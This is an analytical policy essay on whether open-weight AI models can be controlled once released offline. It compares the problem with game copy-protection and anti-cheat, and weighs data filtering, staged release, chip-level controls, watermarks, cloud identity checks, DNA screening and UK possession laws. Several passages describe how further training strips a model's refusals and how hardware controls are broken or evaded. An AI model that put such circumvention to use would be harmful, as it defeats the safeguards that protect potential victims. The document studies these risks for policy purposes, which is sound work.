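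The refusals that developers train into a model are the closest thing it has to a lock, but further training can remove them. Game publishers have to ship the whole game because that is what customers are buying, but AI developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Removing the refusals would not give a user access to knowledge the model never learned.

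Casper and colleagues report mixed results from filtering. It has significantly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. One version used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Another team's attempt with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective. The effects of filtering seem to last longer when it covers a whole scientific field than when it targets a narrow topic or a habit such as rudeness. It is still unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and a model that knew too little to help the intruder with the login page might also be useless to the security tester.

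The copy-protection record applies more directly to models that a developer ships encrypted, for use only on approved devices, because those models start out locked. If a readable copy leaked, it would be as permanent as a cracked game.

### No match to be shut out of

Anti-cheat companies get players to accept updates, security chips and bans because the players want to join a match. Someone running a model offline has no similar reason to accept such controls. Tse and colleagues point out that a company hosting a model can fix a fault for all its users, whereas a fix to an open-weight model works only if the people who build on the model choose to adopt it. People replace old models with better ones, but they can keep the old weights for any task the new model refuses.

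Game companies also get reports from other players who see suspicious behaviour, but nobody else is present when a person misuses a model at home.

The offline user also has a longer-lasting tool than the cheater. A cheat may stop working next week, but a modified model will work as well next year as it does now, and probably on cheaper hardware.

### What carries over

Some lessons from the two industries still apply to AI despite these differences. One is that delay has value. A game earns most of its money early, so a publisher benefits from delaying piracy even if it does nothing more. But delaying when open-weight models gain a dangerous ability helps only if somebody uses the time, for example to fix the software those models could attack.

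Developers can create some delay themselves by offering a model through an API before publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues recommend research on such staged releases, which let a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or its plans. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was available only through the company's API for at least 12 days before anyone could download it. That is long enough to discover an obvious problem but far too short for software companies to fix their products and distribute the fixes.

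Higher costs also deter people. *Extended Report on the Obfuscated Integration of Software Protections* (2019) argues that protection is most effective when attackers give up before they start because they expect too little in return. Even protection they only suspect can have this effect. But deterrence depends on how much attackers stand to gain. A price of $150 a month for a cheat will put off many teenagers but would hardly deter a criminal group hoping to steal millions. With local models, the main cost is hardware, since modified models are free to download. That cost is high for the largest models and close to zero for someone who already owns a gaming computer.

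*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) sorts possible responses to five threats into hardware, software, institutional and legal measures, and finds that none of the four is enough alone. Legal risk deters some suppliers, particularly businesses. Under the European Union's revised product liability rules, for example, a company that deploys a modified model may have to pay for damage the model causes. But liability does little about people who misuse models without a commercial motive. Similarly, game companies could sue cheat sellers who took payments, but Denuvo is still trying to identify one unpaid cracker.

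Finally, companies respond to offline evasion by requiring a connection. Much of the software industry moved its products to company servers, where the leading closed AI models have run from the start. A publisher can decide whether its own game needs a server, but an AI company has no such control over a competitor's model, so a single capable open release gives everyone an offline alternative.

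Gomes worries that restrictions make this worse by pushing people from auditable services to places where nobody can check their use. Gomes argues that supervised and subsidised access would keep more people on monitored services, though not those trying to avoid oversight. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people ignore bans, but not that bans push them offline, because public tools are mostly hosted.

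### Many small harms or one large one

Whether an imperfect control is good enough depends on the kind of harm it should prevent. Suppose n determined people want to misuse a model, and a control stops each of them 95% of the time. Each person has a 5% chance of getting past it, and one person's success does not affect anyone else's. If all of them would do equal harm, the control reduces the expected volume of misuse by 95%. The chance that at least one gets past it is

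1 − 0.95^n

| Determined people | Expected number who get past | Reduction in volume | Chance that at least one gets past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 95% | 23% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 95% | 92% |
| 200 | 10 | 95% | Over 99.99% |

This would be an excellent control for harms that grow with volume, such as fraud and sexual images made without consent. Each additional case hurts someone, so preventing 95% of cases prevents about 95% of the suffering. Game companies have the same kind of problem, which is why EA can call a low rate of affected matches a success.

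The same control looks much weaker against a harm that a single person could cause, such as the release of a dangerous virus. If 200 people each tried once, the control would have to stop all but about one attempt in 3,900 to keep the chance of any success down to 5%. That is nearly 200 times stricter than letting one attempt in 20 through.

But someone who gets past the control may still need materials, skill and luck to cause the disaster. Suppose only one in 100 people who obtain the model's help could complete the attack. With no control, the chance that at least one of the 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With the control, each person's chance falls from 1% to 0.05%, and the chance of at least one success falls to about 10%. A control that some people get past can therefore be well worth having even against a catastrophe, provided the remaining steps are hard. If the model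 made those steps easy too, most of that benefit would disappear.

A control's value also depends on whether people could get the same help elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for how much releasing a model adds to the danger from existing models and other technologies. If an older open-weight model could already do the task, blocking a new one prevents little. They add that a series of releases that each seem harmless could together increase risk substantially.

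### When one success helps everyone

The calculation assumes that people succeed or fail independently, but the break-once problem gives reason to doubt that. If the first person to get past a control shares the method, the other 199 no longer need to be skilled or lucky. The table shows the results for the same 200 people under three assumptions.

| How their attempts are connected | Expected reduction in volume | Chance that at least one gets past |
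|---|---|---|
| Each person succeeds or fails separately | 95% | Over 99.99% |
| The first success is shared with everyone | Almost none | Over 99.99% |
| All face the same obstacle, which either holds for everyone or fails for everyone | 95% on average | 5% |

The control's main strength is limiting the amount of misuse, and it loses that effect when people share workarounds. A model modified to remove its refusals is the clearest example, because one person does the work and thousands can download the result. Cracked games spread the same way after a delay, and shared cheats work until the next update.

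Account bans are closer to the first row. A banned user can learn from others how to return, but still has to open and pay for a new account, and the provider may catch that one as well.

The third row is more hopeful because 200 attempts may be little better than one if everyone has to overcome the same very difficult obstacle. The Xbox One's copy protection worked roughly like this for more than 12 years. Its design defeated all of its owners, so they did not each have a separate 5% chance of success. But the average in that row doesn't show that the result is all-or-nothing. A regulator relying on such a control would see no misuse for years and then might see a great deal.

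A break may not need an attacker. Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining failed in some set-ups within weeks of launch because the company published the wrong driver. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, noted that the cards accepted the driver as genuine and that Nvidia could not stop people redistributing it. An estimate based only on attackers' skill would have left out this risk.

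### The precedents that advocates cite

People who favour chip controls make the comparison themselves, which is one reason to take it seriously. CNAS argues that the technology is practical partly by pointing to the iPhone and to security chips used against cheating. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, which offered between $2 million and $10 million for research on chip controls, cites the iPhone and Nvidia's mining limiter.

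Critics have drawn the same parallel. Rohlf (2024) calls controls on AI chips conceptually very similar to DRM in their design and enforcement. Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, classes them as technological protection measures, the legal term for the locks that anti-circumvention laws protect. Supporters and critics thus both accept that the older systems are relevant, so the failures of those systems should count as evidence if their successes do.

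Apple has succeeded in making the iPhone's restrictions harder to remove. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) quotes CNAS's finding that jailbreaking, or removing these restrictions, was common in the early to mid-2010s. By 2024, publicly known methods worked only on phones that had not been updated for several years. Protection on a device in its owner's hands can therefore improve over time, which the history of PC games alone would not suggest.

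The same paper predicts that controls built into AI chips will have flaws that nobody can repair, unless governments and companies make a major effort that might include replacing millions of chips. It also notes that leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, lack a dedicated hardware security module. One way around the problem would be to put the checks on separate hardware, which engineers could design for security without delaying or redesigning the AI chip.

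The mining limiter is a strange precedent to choose. Even cards with a revised limiter regained 90% of their mining speed within months, according to the mining company quoted in Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. Longview Philanthropy's appeal, which cites research from 2025, gives the limiter as an example of a rule that hardware enforces but does not mention this outcome.

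Its broader, more careful argument is that chip controls do not have to be invulnerable if they make tampering less attractive than the alternatives. It borrows CNAS's distinction between ordinary companies that are not looking for ways to break the rules, covert adversaries who will break them if they expect not to be caught, and hostile states that do not care about being caught. It considers controls most useful against covert adversaries, because the risk of detection can deter them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly recommends hardware that reveals tampering, supported by inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

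Evidence of tampering would not deter a hobbyist with a gaming computer, who expects no inspectors. The hobbyist resembles the hostile state in this one respect, but has far less money and skill.

### How AI chips differ from games

The best objection to the comparison is that a large model is much harder to run than a cracked game. Anyone with an ordinary PC can play a cracked game, but holding Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights takes about $110,000 worth of consumer graphics cards. The darknet argument depends on one leaked copy being able to supply everyone, but most people who obtain a copy of one of the largest models cannot run it.

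Chips are also physical objects, so breaking the security of one does not automatically break the security of another. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes using this to reverse the usual advantage of attackers. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would disable part of the chip unless the block had recently received a valid licence. Even 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of a leading Nvidia chip. An attacker would have to defeat them one by one without damaging the circuits beside them.

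The defender then has the advantage because the attacker must succeed many times. If an attacker had a 99% chance of defeating each block and needed to defeat 1,000 of them, the chance of defeating them all would be 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%.

This again depends on independence, because a thousand copies of one design may share one flaw. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs that rely on different security assumptions. Rohlf argues more generally that a single software flaw could let an attacker defeat every chip with little effort, whereas a good design would force the attacker to repeat the full effort for each chip. The Xbox One was eventually broken by an attack of the second kind, which each owner has to carry out on their own machine.

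Petrie's main aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more by an opponent with a budget of perhaps $1 billion. Repeating a difficult physical attack 10,000 times might well be impractical. Most people with a single gaming card would also be unable to carry out the attack if gaming cards contained such blocks. But the proposal is for AI accelerators, and existing gaming cards don't contain them.

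Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and CNAS argues that a small number of allied countries could ensure that all of these chips include the required controls. Game publishers never had that power over computers, since they could not have persuaded every PC manufacturer to help protect a video game.

That advantage may not last long enough. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only development, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* allows another four years for the controls to become widespread. A programme starting now would therefore finish between 2032 and 2034. The paper warns that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated over a similar period, and Vipra argues that controls would speed this up by giving other countries a reason to build their own chips.

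Smugglers have also evaded existing export controls. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. Even well-enforced controls may not prevent others from catching up. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) observes that the controls limited Chinese companies' computing power but did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model at a much lower cost than its American competitors.

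The stakes are different too. A publisher decides how much to spend on protection by comparing its price with the sales it might save. A government trying to prevent mass deaths could justify spending far more, and could impose burdens that no customer would accept for a game. Much of the older record may therefore show what protection achieved on commercial budgets rather than what is technically possible.

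Higher stakes would make attackers try harder as well. Rohlf expects anyone who wants to escape export controls to invest much more than people invest in unlocking iPhones, and assumes that such an adversary would find and use any flaw. Strong controls also might not stay limited to catastrophic risks. Vipra warns of function creep, in which governments or companies extend a control beyond its original purpose. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which supports research on such controls, already lists enforcing companies' own terms of service as another use.

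## What can still be seen and controlled outside the user's machine

Outsiders can see some of what happens before and after a model runs offline, even though they cannot see it running. A developer has to publish the weights. The user has to download them and find a computer powerful enough to run them, which may mean renting one. If the user then harms somebody, the victim, a company or the police may notice.

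### Before the weights are published

Releases are easy to observe because developers usually announce them. Release is also the last point at which one organisation can decide for everyone. But it is hard to know what a model will be able to do once other people have altered it. Casper and colleagues recommend that testers modify the model themselves before release to find out. They knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests.

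Companies also disagree about which models are safe to publish. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiers of release in which stronger evidence that a model is safe would let its developer release it more openly. The report notes that OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in 2025 for safety reasons, but did so voluntarily. Another company could have published a similar model with hardly any testing.

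Government reviews may not close this gap. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models, although little about the programme is public. Tse and colleagues, by contrast, argue for stricter limits on open models than on hosted ones, because the developer cannot step in after release.

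Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, the partial remedy described earlier, also has to happen before release. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an introduction for policymakers, describes an experiment in which researchers removed material relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then scored near chance on tests of that knowledge. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of such material, they did much worse than unfiltered models. But they could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, so filtering helps most against people who don't already have the right documents.

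Another option is to publish part of a model and keep the rest on the developer's server. Nobody could then run the whole model offline, so this is not an open release in the usual sense, but it could be a step towards one. The model would run more slowly because the user's computer and the server would have to exchange data for every token. Casper and colleagues add that researchers do not yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part.

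### Download sites

A download site can count how often people download each model and may have a record of which accounts did so. It cannot track what they do with the model afterward. Its main control is to refuse to host a model or to remove it.

The number of models makes it hard for hosting sites to check them all. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. If a moderator spent ten minutes on each, checking every model once would take about 330,000 hours, or more than 160 years of full-time work. Automated tests would be faster, but the models vary in design and new ones arrive constantly. Casper and colleagues note that such sites can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

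Removal also depends on the site operator's cooperation. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds images of child sexual abuse online and works to have them taken down. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) says that IWF analysts found 202 custom models for making such images on one dark-web forum in December 2025. Some reproduced the likeness of known victims. Most of the models are small files that adapt a general image model. People can share them privately and use them offline, which makes them very hard to remove.

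Large language model weights are less convenient to share, but their size is only a modest obstacle. At 100 megabits a second, a 15 GB model takes 20 minutes to download, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, at about 1,400 GB, would take 31 hours. A site that removes a dangerous model after a week will stop many people who hadn't yet thought of downloading it, but probably not those who were waiting for it.

### Watermarks and model fingerprints

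Watermarks may help investigators trace where a suspicious image, text or model file came from. An output watermark is a hidden pattern in the text or images a model produces. A model watermark is a pattern in the model's weights, or an unusual response that the developer has trained the model to give. Both have to be added deliberately.

Fingerprinting needs no such preparation, because it looks for similarities between a model and its descendants. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently.

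These methods mostly identify a model, which is less useful when anyone can download it. Suppose police find a watermark in a batch of fraudulent letters. If the letters came from a hosted model, the provider could search its logs for the account that requested them. If they came from an open-weight model, the watermark would only narrow the suspects to everyone who has a copy.

A developer could give each approved user a slightly different copy of the model's weights, so that a leaked copy would identify the user who received it. But this requires the developer to control who gets the weights, which isn't possible after an open release.

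Fingerprints have a more practical use on download sites. If a site has removed a model and someone uploads a modified version under another name, comparing the weights could reveal the connection. The same comparison could help a developer enforce its licence, or help police identify which public model a file on a seized computer came from. Because the method needs the weights, it cannot trace a letter or an image to the model that produced it.

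Watermarks are also less durable in open-weight models. Hosted services add many output watermarks with the software that generates the answer, but people who run their own copy choose that software and can leave the watermarks out. Patterns in the weights are harder to remove, though Tse and colleagues warn that further training can strip them out. Developers also face a trade-off between making a pattern robust and keeping it unnoticeable.

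Files can also carry simpler clues. According to the IWF, a custom model sometimes contains the names of its training images, and an image sometimes records which models and software produced it. Offenders can often remove this information, so tracing tools are most likely to catch people who are careless or don't know it is there. A missing watermark doesn't show whether an image is a photograph or came from a model whose user removed the watermark.

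### Rented computers

Most people would have to rent hardware to run the largest open-weight models, so cloud companies can observe some of these users. Even if a cloud company cannot read their prompts, it can help investigators connect a server to a customer after an attack.

That connection is only as reliable as the company's identity checks. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify who their foreign customers are, and report those who train large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The reporting requirement focused on training, like the AI Act's threshold. A foreigner who rented a server to run a finished model would have had to prove their identity, but the cloud company would not have had to report what they were doing.

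More recent US policy restricts access to chips to control who can rent computing power. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Previously, Chinese developers could use American chips in overseas data centres without importing them.

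This is a stronger control than a location check because it also covers who uses the chip. The government can also penalise a data centre that breaks the rules by withholding the additional chips it will want. But the rule is designed to control which companies get large amounts of computing power, not to detect someone who rents a single server for a weekend to run a harmful model.

Cloud computing is concentrated enough for a few governments to have real influence. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions, or clusters of data centres, in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with graphics processors. China and the United States had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world had 52. If both countries required identity checks, the checks would cover almost half of these regions. American companies also operate many of the others.

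Identity checks would still miss anyone whose model fits on a gaming card, and that group will grow as small models improve.

### Misuse that has come to light

The clearest documented misuse of open-weight models involves image generators rather than language models. Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. Nobody monitors these models while they run, so most evidence of the problem's scale comes from images that people later shared.

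IWF's analysts find these images through public reports and their own searches. In 2025 they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443.

Together, these figures imply that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to about 4,500. Offenders may have switched to video. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that analysts have noticed such a shift, and that the spread of open-source video models in 2025 may have contributed to the rise in videos. But the totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports.

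The number of still images has since risen again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

These figures cannot show how much of the material came from offline models, because offenders also use apps and websites. They probably also miss a great deal. Images that never leave their maker's computer are not counted. Some AI-generated images are so realistic that analysts recognise them as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the event never happened, so others may have been counted as photographs.

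A website can act once an image reaches it. IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* describes new rules from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, that extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services. Hash matching is the kind of fingerprint comparison that Apple planned for iPhones, but websites run it on uploads. Other rules, announced in November 2026 in DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material*, require platforms to remove users as soon as they share such material.

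Hash matching is less effective against AI-generated images than against older material. A photograph that has circulated for years is probably on the hash list, but a model can produce a new image every time. Somebody has to find and assess each new image before websites can recognise it.

Malware is also visible from outside, because it has to run on the victim's computer. The best-known early example of malware using an open-weight model is ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, that the security company ESET announced in August 2025. It used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through the local program Ollama. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a service where people submit suspicious files for checking. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it as a research prototype.

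The episode shows that security companies can detect such a program without help from an AI provider. It does not show that criminals were using one. This kind of detection also would not reveal an attacker who used a local model to write ordinary malware in advance, because the finished program may contain no trace of the model.

### DNA orders

Some plans require a purchase that a supplier can check. Many companies that make DNA to order compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms, and check who the customer is. They can do this whether the customer got advice from a hosted model, a local model or a textbook.

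The earlier example of 200 people attempting a biological attack shows how much a check at this stage could achieve. With unrestricted access to a model, each of them had a 1% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success was 87%. Suppose that all of them need to order DNA, and that screening stops nine out of ten who would otherwise succeed. Each person's chance falls to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one success becomes

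1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

If a control on the model also stopped 95% of them, the figure would fall to about 1%. Screening can therefore be very valuable even though it cannot detect any AI use. The calculation assumes that all suppliers screen orders equally well. If one doesn't, a customer whom the others have refused could try that supplier, and the combined protection would be much weaker.

### Laws against possessing the tool

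A government that cannot watch people use a model can still make it a crime to possess certain models. The UK has gone furthest with the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which creates an offence covering "child sexual abuse image-generators". It would be illegal to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply anything made or adapted to create such images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition includes programs, electronic information and services, so it should cover a file of model weights.

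The images were already illegal in the UK, whether or not AI produced them. The new offence would let police act against someone who has a custom model but no images, or who sells such models. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Home Office says the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose, not AI developers whose general models offenders misuse.

The Act has defences for people who did not know what they had, and for those who received a generator without asking for it and did not keep it for long. It also protects police, intelligence agencies and Ofcom when they are doing their work. The government can allow approved organisations to possess these generators for testing. A download site that did not know it was hosting one commits no offence if it removes the file promptly once it finds out. This gives sites a strong reason to respond to reports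 but a weaker one to search for such files themselves.

The Act received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, but these sections did not take effect then. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, notes that only certain provisions came into force on June 29. In late August, the official text still marked the image-generator sections as not in force. Unless ministers have brought them into force since, possessing such a model is not yet a crime in itself.

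The UK has also created offences covering "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of people. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 15, 2026) gives police guidance on these offences.

Other jurisdictions are moving more slowly. The EU's new ban on AI systems that produce abuse images also covers anyone who intentionally uses a system to make them, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an article by INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines. A separate directive would require member states to use criminal law against systems specially designed or adapted to make such images. The European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on the directive in June 2026, but they still have to adopt it formally, and each country then has to change its own law.

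No US federal law explicitly banned such generators when the IWF published its report in March 2026. A US district court had also ruled that purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images may be constitutionally protected, though producing them is not. A UK-style possession offence could therefore face legal difficulties in the United States.

A possession offence gives police a charge to bring once they have another reason to search a computer, such as a tip from a website, a payment to a seller or an arrest for something else. It does not help them find anyone, but it may deter people who would download a custom model out of curiosity, and it gives police a way to stop sellers, who have to advertise.

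The Act will give UK border officers a new power to require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains child sexual abuse material. Software then takes about 15 seconds to compare the device's contents with a police database of millions of known files. In trials, officers scanned 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70% yielded useful intelligence. These travellers were probably not a random selection, so the rate is weak evidence about travellers in general. Like hash matching on websites, the scan can't recognise newly generated images. It also doesn't search for the models that make them.

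This legal approach works best for tools with a single, clearly criminal purpose. A custom model trained on the likeness of an abuse victim has no innocent use for an ordinary owner. But a law against possessing a general model, like the one the intruder uses on the login page, would make the security tester a criminal too. Models trained specifically for fraud or hacking might be easier to ban, but security researchers would need broad exemptions.

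### Should governments restrict dangerous open releases?

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that governments should test open-weight models in the same way as closed ones and ban any that fail. He calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea. His proposal relies on companies that the law can reach. A US ban would bind sites such as Hugging Face, where people get weights, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose servers people use to run them.

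Testing an open model is worthwhile if testers modify it first, as Casper and colleagues recommend, because the result then describes the model that a malicious user would have. A common objection is that testing is pointless because users can remove an open model's safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes defeat a closed model's safeguards too, and that this is no reason to leave them out. His reply is weaker than it seems, because a provider can repair a hosted model and ban the user.

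Another objection is that a ban would stop only law-abiding people. MacCarthy points out that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images even though some people will always break the bans. A banned model would become harder to find and less attractive to ordinary users. This argument is convincing for casual misuse, but he goes too far in suggesting that criminals would have to use a major download site or cloud company. People shared films and music for decades without either, and the 202 custom models on the dark-web forum show that people already share image models this way.

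Restrictions would probably work better on large models than on small ones, because a cloud company could refuse to run an illegal copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, while people can run a model that fits on a gaming card without anyone's help. A ban would therefore have to come before the weights were public, but the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies. MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot easily reach abroad. He wants the United States to cooperate with China on narrow, shared dangers, and to gain leverage by requiring safety tests for any model sold in the American market.

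Gomes, by contrast, expects restrictions on their own to push people out of sight, towards smuggled chips, informal copies or providers in countries with weaker rules. Restrictions would also heavily burden countries without enough computing power to train their own models. Their only alternative to depending on a foreign company's API may be to adapt a downloaded model.

This argument is stronger against broad restrictions than against MacCarthy's narrower ban. A hospital in Brazil that lost access to one dangerous model could use another that had passed its tests. The number of people who would turn to illegal copies also matters. By the same formula used for banned API users, if a third of potential misusers found an illegal copy and could still do 90% of the harm, the ban would prevent about 70% of it. Gomes is right that authorities would know less about the people who still used the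 model, but there could be far fewer of them.

Gomes would prefer to keep models widely available and put safeguards in the hardware that runs them, under an international body with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency. That would preserve the benefits of openness, but until home computers had the necessary hardware, small models could be released without restriction and run at home with no check on their use.

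A third approach is to accept that dangerous abilities will eventually spread and use the time before they do to prepare, so that they cause less harm. The Centre for Future Generations calls for investment in public institutions and wider resilience while there is still time to act. Tse and colleagues treat resilience as one of four factors that determine how risky a release is, so the same model can be more dangerous in a less prepared society.

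In cybersecurity, for example, software companies can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses during the roughly four to seven months before an open model catches up. Open-weight models can also help defenders, who can run them on their own systems without sending sensitive code to anyone.

The main problem is speed. GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox before users had received the fixes, and many organisations take far longer to update their software. A hospital with old equipment may need years. The cost of preparing also often falls on potential victims rather than on the company that released the model. For these reasons, the Centre for Future Generations wants resilience to accompany tiered release, not replace it.

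How much preparation can achieve also depends on the harm. Software companies can fix a weakness before anyone exploits it, and DNA suppliers can improve their screening before a more capable model appears. There is no equivalent fix for a child whose likeness someone has put into an abuse image, because websites can remove copies and police can find the person responsible only after the harm has occurred. The case for keeping a model's weights private is therefore particularly strong when the model can easily make such images.
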